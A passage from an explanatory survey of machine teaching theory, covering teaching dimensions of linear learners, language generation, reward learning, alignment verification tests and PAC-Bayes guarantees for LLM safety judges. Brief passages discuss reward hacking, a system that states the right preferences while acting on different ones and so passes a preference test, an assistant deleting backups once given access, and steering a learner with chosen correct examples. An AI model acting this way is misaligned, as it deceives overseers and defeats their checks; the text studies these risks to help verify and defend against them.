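A consistent learner may output any rule that fits the examples, but real learning programs choose one by a fixed method. A teacher who knows the method can choose examples to suit it. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate this with the cut-off on the real line. A support vector machine (SVM), which is a maximum-margin classifier, places the cut-off midway between the highest no and the lowest yes. The examples "0.5: no" and "0.7: yes" therefore teach it 0.6 exactly, as does any other pair with the no below 0.6 and the yes the same distance above it.

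Liu and Zhu worked out the smallest number of examples for several linear learners. A linear learner multiplies each numerical feature by a weight and adds up the results, sometimes with a constant term. It chooses the weights *w* that minimise

total loss on the examples + (λ/2) · ‖*w*‖².

The loss measures how badly the weights fit an example, ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily large weights are penalized. Ridge regression predicts a number and uses the squared error as its loss. SVMs and logistic regression assign yes-or-no labels. An SVM's loss is zero once an example is far enough on the right side of the boundary, while logistic regression's loss only approaches zero.

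For SVMs and logistic regression, the teacher may want to convey the exact weights or only the decision boundary, which separates yes from no. The boundary is easier to teach because multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. In the table, ⌈ ⌉ means rounded up to a whole number.

| Learner | Exact weights, no constant | Exact weights and constant | Boundary only, no constant | Boundary only, with constant |
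|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| SVM | ⌈λ‖*w*‖²⌉ | 2⌈λ‖*w*‖²/2⌉ | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | ⌈λ‖*w*‖²/0.2785⌉ | 2⌈λ‖*w*‖²/0.557⌉ | 1 | 2 |

The two formulas for exact weights and a constant in SVMs and logistic regression may give a number that is one too high because of rounding. All the values are for target weights that are not all zero.

Suppose the target weights are 3 and 4, so that ‖*w*‖² is 25, with λ = 1 and no constant. Ridge regression learns these weights from one example with feature values 3 and 4 and the label 26. The target weights would give 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, so the label is too high by 1. The teacher has to exaggerate the label because the penalty on large weights pulls the learned weights towards zero.

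An SVM needs 25 copies of a single correct example to learn the same weights. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and each copy can offset only a limited part of that pull because it stops affecting the weights once it is far enough on the right side of the boundary. Logistic regression needs 90 copies. If only the boundary matters, one example is enough for either learner.

None of these numbers depends on how many features there are, because the penalty determines every part of the answer that the examples leave open. Without a penalty, the teacher would need at least one example per feature.

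For the email rule, the number of examples falls from 512 for every consistent learner of threshold rules to two for an SVM. But Liu and Zhu let the teacher construct any combination of feature values. The two examples could be a message that is 80% of the way to meeting each of the three conditions, labelled no, and one that is 90% of the way, labelled yes, with the other seven features the same in both. No such messages exist. György and colleagues proved a limit of 22 examples for a maximum-margin classifier, which applies to messages with ordinary yes/no features.

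These small sets work only if the teacher knows the learner's settings. If λ is 2 instead of 1, the ridge regression example teaches weights of about 2.89 and 3.85. Adding correct examples can also make the learner's rule wrong. Suppose the SVM has learned the cut-off 0.6 from "0.5: no" and "0.7: yes", and then sees the correct example "0.58: no". It moves the cut-off to 0.64 and stops quarantining emails with scores from 0.6 up to 0.64. The method therefore fails the Goldman–Mathias criterion, which requires the learner to keep the right answer when it sees more correct examples. A later section discusses the empirical question of whether a handful of examples can steer a language model like this.

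### Correct examples that teach a different rule

Because the learner's choice depends on which correct examples it sees, someone can use correct examples to teach it the wrong rule. Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, study this possibility in a simplified legal system where a lower court learns its rule from a higher court's past rulings. A litigator knows the higher court's rule and the lower court's learning method. The litigator can't choose how the higher court rules, but can choose which cases to bring to it in order to change how the lower court decides later ones.

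Suppose the higher court awards damages when the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.5. The litigator wants the lower court to require 0.6. If there are no earlier rulings, the litigator can bring one case at 0.45, which the higher court rejects, and one at 0.75, which it grants. A lower court that learns like an SVM sets its cut-off midway between the two, at 0.6. It then rejects claims between 0.5 and 0.6 that the higher court would grant, although both rulings it learned from were correct.

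Dutz and colleagues proved that if any set of new cases can make an SVM learn a given linear rule, two freely chosen cases can do it. Earlier rulings can make the rule impossible to teach. When the two boundaries are parallel, as in this example, the litigator can succeed only if no earlier case is closer to the litigator's boundary than the higher court's boundary is. One earlier award at 0.55 would therefore have stopped the litigator. When the boundaries cross, the litigator can succeed only if the angle between the two weight vectors is less than 90 degrees, the two rules agree on every earlier case, and no earlier case lies exactly on the litigator's boundary.

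A litigator who has to choose from a pool of real disputes may need more cases, but never more than *d* + 1 if the rule uses *d* features. In another version of the model, the litigator may benefit from losing. The lower court copies the ruling in the most similar earlier case and grants every claim if there are no earlier cases. A litigator who wants most claims rejected can bring a claim they want granted but know the higher court will reject. The lower court then rejects everything, which is closer to what the litigator wants.

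Dutz and colleagues acknowledge that we may learn nothing about real courts from such a simple model. The model shows a risk for a developer who trains an assistant on examples from outsiders, and checking every label won't remove it. Adding correct examples close to the intended boundary gives some protection, as the award at 0.55 does here.

### Preferring simpler rules

A learner can also settle on an exact cut-off if it prefers simpler rules. Suppose the cut-offs are fractions between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the one with the smallest denominator that fits the examples. "0.5: no" and "0.6: yes" leave infinitely many possible cut-offs, but 3/5 has the smallest denominator among them. Only finitely many fractions between 0 and 1 have a denominator no larger than the target's, so the teacher needs to exclude only the nearest one on either side. Two examples are therefore enough for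 any cut-off. Further correct examples don't change the learner's choice, because they only rule out other cut-offs.

The same idea works for any class that the learner can order so that only finitely many rules come before each rule. At most one example per earlier rule is then enough. Formulas of the full modal language have no finite characterisations, but for a fixed list of features, only finitely many formulas are shorter than any given formula. The same is true of computer programs, so a learner that always chose the shortest program that fits could in principle use finitely many examples to learn any rule a computer can apply. In practice, this learner would need a limit on running time, because it can't always tell whether a program that is still running will ever give an answer.

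Counting examples can be misleading when they can be of any length. With the preference for small denominators, the cut-off 0.617 also takes two examples, such as "0.616999: no" and "0.617: yes". If the first were "0.61699: no", the learner would choose 443/718, which has a smaller denominator than 617/1000. The original two examples contain nine digits after the decimal points, compared with two in the examples for the cut-off 0.6. In 2019, Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri introduced teaching size, which measures the total size of the examples instead of their number.

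*On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (Håvardstun, Kratochvíl and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure called Greedy that assigns examples to rules in this model. The teacher and the learner agree on an order for the rules and an order for the situations. Greedy goes through the possible sets of labelled examples, starting with the smallest, and assigns each set to the first rule that fits it and doesn't have a set yet. The learner can run the same procedure to find which rule a set stands for.

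Greedy uses a large set only when the class contains many rules. Before it assigns three examples to a rule, it must already have assigned each pair of situations, with that rule's labels, to a different rule. The email assistant has 523,776 pairs of messages but only 59,049 checklists, so no checklist can need more than two examples, whatever the agreed order.

As this argument continues to smaller and smaller sets, the number of additional rules that must exist at each step depends on how the known rules label the situations. Håvardstun and colleagues proved a conjecture that this number is smallest when the rules' labels, written as zeros and ones, are the binary numbers from zero upwards.

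Greedy can be fragile in the same way as the SVM. It assigns the empty set to the first checklist in the order, so the teacher conveys that checklist by showing no examples. The next example set that fits this checklist is assigned to a different one, so adding a correct example makes the learner abandon the right answer. A learner that always chooses the simplest rule that fits doesn't have this problem, but it may need more examples, up to 11 for the checklists if it prefers fewer conditions.

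The teacher must also know what the learner considers simple. If 0.3 is labelled "no" and 0.4 is labelled "yes", a learner that prefers small denominators chooses 1/3, while one that prefers short decimals chooses 0.4.

### Identifying a language from positive examples

Linguists and computer scientists have long studied learners that see only examples labelled yes. Children seem to learn their language mostly from sentences they hear, with little correction. In 1967, E. Mark Gold modelled a language as a set of acceptable sentences. The learner sees every acceptable sentence sooner or later, in any order, and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right guess. It doesn't have to know when it has done so, so a finite teaching set isn't necessary.

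Even this weaker goal is impossible for some simple classes. Gold's example, which Beros and colleagues mention, consists of one infinite language and all its finite subsets. Suppose a learner could identify all of them. We show it the first sentence of the infinite language repeatedly until it guesses the language that contains only that sentence. We then add the second sentence and repeat both until it guesses the language that contains only those two, and so on. If the learner never makes the right guess at some stage, it fails on that finite language. Otherwise it sees every sentence of the infinite language but never stops changing its guess, so it fails on the infinite language.

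In 1980 Angluin found the condition that makes identification possible. Each language in the class must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its sentences that no smaller language in the class contains, where "smaller" means lying entirely within the first language. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can safely guess that language as long as every sentence so far fits. If the guess is wrong, the true language contains a sentence outside the guessed one, and that sentence will eventually appear. The infinite language in Gold's example has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its sentences is itself a smaller language in the class.

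### Producing valid sentences without identifying the language

A system that writes text may not need to identify the language at all. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a weaker goal called language generation in the limit. After some point, the system must produce only new sentences that belong to the target language. They proved that this is possible for every class of infinite languages that can be arranged in a list. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies how many well-chosen sentences such a system needs to see. A set of examples counts only if the system also succeeds on every longer sequence of acceptable sentences that contains the set, which prevents the teacher from using the examples as a code.

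One of their classes is an infinite version of the one-exception class. The sentences are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are acceptable or all but one. No learner can identify every language in this class from acceptable sentences, because "all" has no tell-tale. But a generator can stick to sentences numbered higher than any it has seen. If sentence 7 is the exception, everything the generator produces after seeing sentence 8 is valid. Mansouri and colleagues report a general result by Li and colleagues that one example per language is enough for every class that can be arranged in a list.

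This generator keeps changing the set of sentences it may produce, and it never determines whether that set is valid. Mansouri and colleagues therefore consider two stricter goals. Stable generation requires the set to eventually stop changing. Certifiable generation also requires that the generator can verify from the examples that every sentence in its set is valid.

Stable generation is impossible for the class of rules that accept every sentence with at most one exception. If all sentences are acceptable, a stable generator must reach a point after which no further example changes the set of sentences it can produce. That set is infinite, so it contains a sentence the generator hasn't been shown. If that sentence were the exception, the generator could have been shown the same examples, and it would go on producing the sentence forever.

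Stable generation becomes possible if the generator is told that there is exactly one exception. It can guess that the exception is the lowest-numbered sentence it hasn't seen, and this guess is eventually correct. It still can't certify its output, because that sentence might yet appear among the examples. If it can also make membership queries, it can query each guess, and the first "no" confirms that the guessed sentence is the exception.

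The stricter goals can take more examples. Suppose an assistant may write one of the following:

- all German sentences and up to three particular English ones
- all English sentences and up to three particular German ones
- all sentences in both languages

Three German examples don't show that German is generally allowed, because they could be the three exceptions, but a fourth proves that it is. Mansouri and colleagues use a class of this form to show that stable and certifiable generation can take any given number of examples, while generation without these requirements takes only one.

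For a finite class of infinite languages, one example is always enough for generation, even certifiable generation, but identification can take far more. Suppose a language contains either every string of zeros and ones or all but one, where the missing string has fewer than ten digits. This gives 1,024 possible languages. To identify the language that contains every string, the learner must see all 1,023 short strings, counting the empty one. A generator needs no examples here, because it can always produce strings with ten or more digits.

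In some classes, the examples don't even need to be well chosen. Mansouri and colleagues consider languages defined by a pattern of variables, such as *xx*, which describes every string made of the same part written twice. Suppose the generator is given the string "0101". If it replaces every 0 with one string and every 1 with another, the result still fits the pattern, whatever the pattern is. One non-empty example is therefore enough to produce infinitely many valid strings. The generator may need a second example if the first is the empty string, which belongs to all of these languages. With an alphabet of two symbols, no learner can identify all these languages from positive examples.

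Generation requires less than identification because the system can choose which valid sentences to produce. An email assistant could succeed at generation by sending only a narrow range of harmless messages, but it still might not know whether a particular message its user wants to send is allowed.

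## Specifying reward functions and policies

The rules in the earlier sections classify each situation as yes or no. Many AI systems take a series of actions, and each action affects what they can do next. A policy assigns an action to every state the system can be in, so it is a rule with more than two possible labels. The simplest labelled example is a demonstration, a state paired with the right action. If every policy is possible, a demonstration determines the policy's action only in the state it shows, as with unrestricted yes/no rules.

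Developers can shrink the class by assuming that the behaviour follows from a reward function, which gives each state a number. The robot chooses the actions that lead to the highest total reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes the reward at each step count less than the reward at the step before. Inferring the reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Most work on teaching assumes that the reward is linear, meaning that each feature of a state has a weight and the reward is the sum of the weights of the features present. Examples then rule out the weights under which other actions would have led to a higher total reward.

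### How each example cuts the space of weights

Suppose a person demonstrates action *a* in state *s*. The learner concludes that no other action *b* would have earned more. Let μ(*s*, *a*) list how much of each feature the robot can expect to encounter, after discounting, if it takes *a* and then follows the demonstrated policy. With weights *w*, the total reward is *w* · μ(*s*, *a*), so for every other action *b*,

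*w* · (μ(*s*, *a*) − μ(*s*, *b*)) ≥ 0.

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which for two features is one side of a line through the origin. A preference between two courses of action gives the same kind of inequality, whose coefficients are the feature totals of the preferred course minus those of the other. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone.

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) work through an example on a six-cell grid, where a run ends at the goal. The table shows the target policy.

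| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| goal | grey: move left | white: move down |
| white: move up | white: move left | white: move left |

The two features are white and grey, the goal counts as white, and γ is 0.9. From the top right, the robot could reach the goal in two steps by crossing the grey cell, but under the policy it goes around the cell in four. The single demonstration of moving down from the top right rules out two kinds of weights.

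- Moving down gives a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 4.095 white cells. Moving left gives 1.81 white cells and 0.9 grey ones. Moving down is at least as good only if *w*(grey) ≤ 2.539 · *w*(white).
- Moving up or right runs into a wall and delays the rest by one step, which adds 0.59 white cells to the total. The demonstration therefore shows that *w*(white) ≤ 0.

Brown and Niekum obtain the same two constraints from the whole policy, so demonstrating the policy in the other cells adds no further constraints. If a white cell carries a penalty of 1, a grey cell must carry a penalty of at least 2.539.

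A demonstration that starts at the bottom right shows three correct moves but is less informative. From there, the route through the grey cell is as long as the route around it, so the learner can conclude only that the penalty for grey is at least as large as the penalty for white. It might infer a penalty of 2 for grey, which fits all three moves, and then cross the grey cell when it starts at the top right.

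Two preferences also produce the full cone. The person prefers going around the grey cell to crossing it, and prefers going straight to the goal to hitting a wall first. One demonstration was enough to produce the same cone because it showed the person choosing one action over three others.

### Choosing the fewest demonstrations

In 2012, Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes proposed repeatedly adding the demonstration that shrinks the cone most. As Brown and Niekum describe it, the method estimates the cone's volume from random points. It stops too early when two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both. With three features, the weights must then lie on a plane, which has no volume, so the method stops even though the plane still contains many different weights.

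Brown and Niekum instead treat the problem as set cover, where each demonstration covers some of the half-spaces that define the target cone. Their method first discards half-spaces that the others imply, then chooses demonstrations greedily. They compared the methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A learner inferred a reward from the demonstrations, and Brown and Niekum counted the cells where its policy chose a wrong action.

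| How the demonstrations were chosen | Average number | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest volume, ten million random points | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Set cover, without discarding implied half-spaces | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |

Set cover used about as many demonstrations as random choice, so its advantage here was accuracy. The volume method stopped too early, but Brown and Niekum had replaced its adjustable stopping threshold with a rule of their own, and they were comparing it with a rival method they had developed. The linear reward accounts for much of the saving, since about 17 demonstrations were nearly enough for 81 cells.

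Brown and Niekum claim that their method comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the smallest number of demonstrations. That factor applies to the related problem of covering as much as possible with a fixed number of sets. For a complete cover, the greedy method has only the logarithmic guarantee described earlier.

They also used set cover as a benchmark for learners that choose which state to ask about. On 100 random 10 × 10 grids, asking about the states where the learner was most uncertain about the action ended up no better than asking about random states. The best strategy came close to matching the set-cover demonstrations. Another of their learners assumes that the teacher chose demonstrations to be informative, like the cooperative learners described earlier. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned more than a standard learner did from the same demonstrations.

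### Teaching with rewards

Some teachers can't demonstrate the right action but can give rewards, as a dog trainer does with treats. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of teaching. A Q-learner keeps a table with a score for every action in every state. It usually takes the action with the highest score, but with probability *e* it tries another one. After each step, it uses the reward to update one score.

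The teacher knows the learner's table and update method and can give a reward of any size, so a single reward can move an action to the top or bottom of its state's ranking. Zhang and colleagues define the teaching dimension as the expected number of steps for the hardest combination of target policy, starting table and environment. This number depends on what else the teacher controls. In the table below, *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps before the environment resets, *D* the number of steps to the state that is hardest to reach, and *p* the smallest non-zero transition probability.

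| What the teacher controls besides the reward | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| The state, the action and the next state | *S* |
| The state and the next state | *S*(*A* − 1) |
| The next state, among those possible in the environment | on the order of *SAH* / (1 − *e*)^*D* |
| Nothing else | on the order of *SAH* / ((1 − *e*)*p*)^*D* |

With full control, the teacher needs one step per state, because a large enough reward puts the target action first. If the learner picks its own actions and ranks the target action last, the teacher has to punish each of the *A* − 1 actions above it.

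The last two teachers must also get the learner to each state. In the worst case, the learner must follow a corridor of *D* steps to get there, and any exploratory action sends it to a dead end until the next reset. A learner that never explores at random is the easiest to teach. If the corridor has ten steps and the learner explores 10% of the time, it gets through in about one attempt in three. If each correct move also works only half the time, that falls to about one in 2,900.

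All four numbers are at least *S*, because the table scores each state separately and what the learner finds out in one state doesn't carry over to another. A learner that only needs close to the highest total reward can ignore states it almost never reaches, but this teacher has to cover every state because the target is exact.

### Testing a system that has already learned

Sometimes a developer needs to check a policy rather than teach one. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) design a "driver's test" for this in *Value Alignment Verification*. A robot passes if its policy is optimal under the person's reward from every starting state. They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it maximises some reward of its own. For most of their results, they also assume that this reward is linear in the same features as the person's.

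Under these assumptions, we need only check that the robot's weights lie inside the person's cone, away from its edges. At an edge, the robot is indifferent between a right action and a wrong one. In the six-cell grid, a robot whose penalty for grey is exactly 2.539 times its penalty for white may take either route. A robot whose weights are all zero fits every demonstration and may take any action.

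The test can be as short as two preference questions. In one grid, the person's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water. The person can verify any rational robot by asking whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary cells, and whether it would rather cross ordinary cells than water.

Brown and colleagues also tried a driving simulator where a program has to infer the tester's reward from preferences. One six-question test, selected from 100 preferences, classified all the simulated rewards correctly. With the researchers' own real preferences, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set they had tried to balance between aligned and misaligned rewards. They decided which rewards were aligned by checking whether a drive looked reasonable, which they call "unjustified" because it misses states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

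If the tester can only observe actions and can't assume that the robot is rational, no finite test gives certainty. Brown and colleagues point out that a robot acting at random may choose correctly every time by chance. The rationality assumption also guarantees that the robot's answers match its actions. Without it, a system that states the right preferences but acts on different ones would pass the preference test.

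### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

Even unlimited data may be consistent with several reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes this ambiguity in terms of the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same. For example, multiplying a reward function by a positive number never changes which actions are best.

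Another such change, called potential shaping, assigns an arbitrary number Φ(*s*) to every state *s* and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Over a whole course of action, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the robot can't influence, so the best actions stay the same in every environment.

Other changes to the reward function are harmless only in the training environment. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for these outcomes have the same average as rewards of 0 and 10, so perfect demonstrations can't distinguish them. If the first outcome later becomes 90% likely, the averages become 9 and 1. A robot that could earn 5.5 by doing something else would then take the action under the first reward function and avoid it under the second. A stated preference between the two outcomes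 would have shown which reward function was right.

Transitions that are impossible in training can have any reward without affecting behaviour there. If an email assistant can't delete backups during training, rewards of 100 and −100 for deleting them produce the same behaviour. The behaviour differs once an update gives the assistant access to the backups.

Skalse and colleagues point out that a developer often doesn't need to identify the reward, because all the rewards that fit the data may lead to the same result. They call this ambiguity tolerance. If *f* turns a reward into the data and *g* turns it into the result the developer wants, the data are sufficient when

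*f*(*R*′) = *f*(*R*) implies *g*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*).

In the six-cell grid, grey costs of 3 and 100 give the same policy, so no number of demonstrations there can distinguish them. A developer who uses the robot only in that grid has no reason to care which it has learned. But if the route around the grey cell becomes two cells longer, going around is best only when the grey cost is above about 3.79. A robot that learned a cost of 3 would then cross the grey cell, while one that learned 100 would still go around.

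Demonstrations in more environments help, but each set of environments leaves its own ambiguity. If crossing the grey cell costs more than about 9.1, the robot would rather wander over white cells forever than cross it, so costs of 10 and 100 lead to the same choice however long the detour is. If the shorter route only carries a 5% risk of slipping onto the grey cell, that risk adds about 0.5 to the route's cost for a robot with a grey cost of 10 and about 5 for one with a grey cost of 100, so the two may choose different routes.

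Imperfect demonstrations can reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues include a model in which people choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. In this model, a person choosing between two actions might pick the better one 73% of the time. Doubling the reward raises this to 88%, although the better action is the same. A learner that knows how error-prone the person is can therefore use the frequency of mistakes to infer how much better one action is than the other.

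Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can design environments can verify a rational robot with just two of them. The verification holds in every environment with the same states and reward, up to a chosen loss ε in total reward. They don't require the person's reward to be linear, but they scale it to run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

In each test environment, the robot can either stay where it is or take a gamble that moves it to the best state or the worst one. Take a state with a reward of 0.7, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2. In the first environment, the gamble has a 69% chance of reaching the best state, so the robot should stay. In the second, the chance is 71%, so it should gamble. If the robot chooses correctly for every state, its scaled reward is within 0.01 of the person's in each one, which is close enough for the guarantee.

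The two "queries" are large, since each requires a complete policy. With 1,000 states, the tester has to check 1,996 choices. The permitted margin shrinks as γ approaches 1, so the tester must set it for the highest γ the robot will use. A robot that gives every state the same reward could pass by luck, so the tester has to exclude that case separately. The test covers new actions and new transition probabilities, but not states missing from the tester's list. In the backup example, the tester would have to include a state in which the backups are gone.

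### Agreeing on many objectives

These tests involve one person with one reward. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much *N* agents, both people and AI systems, must communicate to agree on *M* objectives. The objectives might include honesty, harmlessness and privacy, and each applies to a space of *D* situations. The agents start with different private information and exchange judgements, such as ratings, safety flags or preferences between two answers, until they approximately agree on every objective.

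Nayebi first assumes that all the agents cooperate, reason perfectly with probabilities and have unlimited computing power. Even then, a lower bound on the communication needed shows that agreement is intractable when there are very many objectives or agents. In the extreme case, each situation has its own objective. This case resembles the class of all email rules, where an example gives no information about any other situation. The lower bound also grows with *D* for a broad family of ways to communicate.

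The second set of results drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. Messages take time and contain noise, and asking a person can take longer than asking an AI system. The time needed to reach agreement can then grow exponentially with *D*. Nayebi argues that if agreement is already inefficient for ideal agents, developers shouldn't attempt it with real ones. He recommends choosing a small set of widely shared objectives for each context and concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

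These are worst-case bounds, and objectives with a common structure may take much less communication. Nayebi advises developers to exploit such structure. He also concludes that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable for limited agents in large spaces of situations. A lower bound on communication doesn't establish this, because it shows only that some disagreement will remain when time runs out. To hack its reward, a system must also reach the situations where the disagreement lies and gain from acting on it.

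## Which assumptions of the bounds real AI systems meet

The office assistant in the earlier sections registered ten features of each message and could choose only from certain rules. An assistant built on a large language model instead receives the message's full text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its answers. Suppose the model only has to answer yes or no when asked whether it may send a message. Each setting of the parameters then gives a rule, and together these rules make up the rule class.

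### A finite class can still be too large

The class is finite, because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits and the model accepts a limited number of tokens. The teaching dimension is therefore finite too, but it could still be far too large to be practical. There are 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 possible prompts (input texts) of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If every way of labelling them were a possible rule, the developer would have to label every prompt.

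The parameters can't produce that many rules. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits, and so at most 2^(128 billion) settings. If each setting computed a different rule, the counting bound from the section on teaching sets would give

*m* ≥ 128 billion / log₂(2 × 10^5000) ≈ 128 billion / 16,611 ≈ 7.7 million

examples for the hardest rule. Developers often leave the original parameters unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. For an adapter with 10 million parameters, the same calculation gives about 9,600 examples.

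These figures only illustrate the scale. Many settings compute the same rule. For instance, swapping two units inside the network, together with their connections, doesn't change any answer. This reduces the number of distinct rules, which lowers the bound. But the hardest rule may need far more examples than the bound. Storing one particular prompt takes about 16,600 bits, a tiny fraction of 128 billion. If, for every prompt, some setting forbids sending on all prompts except that one, then teaching "never send" takes all 10^5000 prompts, just as it took all 1,024 messages with the checklists.

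If we count every setting as a separate rule, then even with an accepted error of up to 1%, the PAC bound used for the checklists still gives about 8.9 trillion random examples for the whole model and 11 billion for the adapter.

### Training favours some rules over others

The strongest reply is that training is more likely to produce some of these rules than others. If it usually produces simple ones, the class that matters is much smaller than the number of parameters suggests. PAC-Bayes bounds turn this idea into a guarantee by giving each rule a weight before anyone looks at the examples. In the version researchers mostly use for language models, the weight is 2^(−*b*), where *b* is the length in bits of a compressed file from which a computer can reconstruct the rule. If no file is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1.

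The proof for the checklists divided the permitted risk of failure, δ, equally among all the rules. Here each rule gets a share of δ in proportion to its weight. A rule that fits all *m* random examples then has an error of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

*m* ≥ (*b* · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of rules in the class no longer appears in the bound. For an 80-bit file, about 6,000 examples are enough when ε and δ are both 0.01, however many parameters the model has.

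For a long time, such bounds were vacuous for language models, meaning they guaranteed nothing useful. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reported the first exceptions, for models with up to about 800 million parameters, and found that larger models gave better bounds. But according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the models with these bounds were compressed variants of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and wrote ungrammatical text. That paper counted each token, rather than each document, as a data point, which made the sample much larger, and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

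*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a method that produces shorter descriptions. A student model generates candidate texts, and a more advanced teacher model selects the ones the student trains on. Anyone with the student's starting point and the same random numbers can regenerate the candidates, so the file only has to record the teacher's selections, which take few bits when the two models largely agree. The file's length doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, but it comes to about one bit per parameter for models whose size and training data make the best use of a given amount of computing power. If we count only rules that 8 billion bits can describe, the figure of 7.7 million examples falls to about 480,000.

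Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, and these bounds improve as the models grow. This is good evidence that counting parameters greatly overstates how complex the learned functions are. But the bounds concern how well a model predicts text from the same source as its training data, and a model can predict emails very well without following any particular rule about sending them.

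### What a certificate for a safety judge covers

A bound for yes/no decisions is closer to the developer's problem. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, study models that judge whether another model's response to a prompt is safe. They train an adapter for an existing judge and leave the judge's own parameters unchanged. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adapter has one number for each of the judge's 32 layers. They round each number to two bits and add 16 bits for a common scale, for a total of 80 bits.

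The rule class of a language model can also be written down this way. It consists of the existing judge and every version of it that an adapter can produce. What the judge learned earlier adds nothing to the description length, as long as the developer chose the judge without using the labelled examples. Similarly, a prompt adds nothing if the developer wrote it before looking at the examples, but it counts towards the length if the developer used them to choose it. Specifying a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 1,660 bits if all such prompts start with equal weight. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) proposes more informative starting weights for prompts, because the number of possible prompts can otherwise make the bounds vacuous.

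Lamb and colleagues tested five judges on four datasets. With LoRA, the standard type of adapter, every bound was vacuous. This was true even on a dataset of about 300,000 examples, where the adapters took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. The most compact adapters gave useful bounds on all four datasets, including one with only 792 examples.

On the largest dataset, the bounds for the most compact adapters guaranteed with 95% confidence an error rate of at most 17% to 23%, depending on the judge. Most of that comes from the judges' mistakes on the examples, and the length of the description adds only one or two percentage points. The length matters much more on the smallest dataset. Even if a judge with an 80-bit adapter made no mistakes on the 792 examples, the bound would still be about 8%.

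By comparison, a developer who sets aside 200 examples and sees no mistakes on them can use the rule of three to put an upper limit of 1.5% on the error rate, whatever the size of the model. The PAC-Bayes bound instead lets the developer train on all the labelled examples and still get a guarantee. It also helps explain why a few hundred examples can be enough to adapt a model with billions of parameters. Fresh examples are often better for checking a finished system.

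Both kinds of guarantee depend on where the situations come from. Lamb and colleagues therefore note that the developer needs a new certificate after changing the model that writes the responses, its settings, its instructions or the mix of prompts.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

More than one rule can meet the same certified error rate. Two judges that each have an error rate of 17% could disagree on up to 34% of cases from the source that the certificate covers, and on any number of cases from elsewhere. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, call this kind of problem underspecification. Many settings of a network's parameters can fit the training data equally well but solve the task in different ways, so they behave differently in new situations. They conclude that standard tests can't provide enough assurance, and that researchers need to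 understand how training data shape a model's internal structure.

Training may even end with the wrong rule when the data do single out the right one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base this argument on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs how well each solution fits the data against how complex it is. Suppose one solution is simple but wrong and another is right but more complex. Ignoring smaller terms, the learner prefers the wrong one as long as

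*n* / ln *n* < (extra complexity of the right solution) / (extra loss of the wrong solution per example),

where *n* is the number of examples. Suppose the wrong solution ignores an exception that occurs in one case in a thousand, and each time this adds 1 to its loss. The extra loss per example is then 0.001. If the right solution is more complex by 10 on the theory's scale, the learner prefers the wrong one until it has seen about 117,000 examples.

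This learner keeps the wrong solution and accepts the mistakes, whereas a consistent learner would drop it at the first example of the exception. PAC-Bayes bounds still apply to such a learner because they add its measured mistakes to the bound, but a teaching set no longer guarantees that it learns the right rule. The developer can increase the extra loss of the wrong solution by making the exception more common in the training data, but only if they know about the exception. With the exception in one case in ten, the learner would switch to the right solution after about 650 examples.

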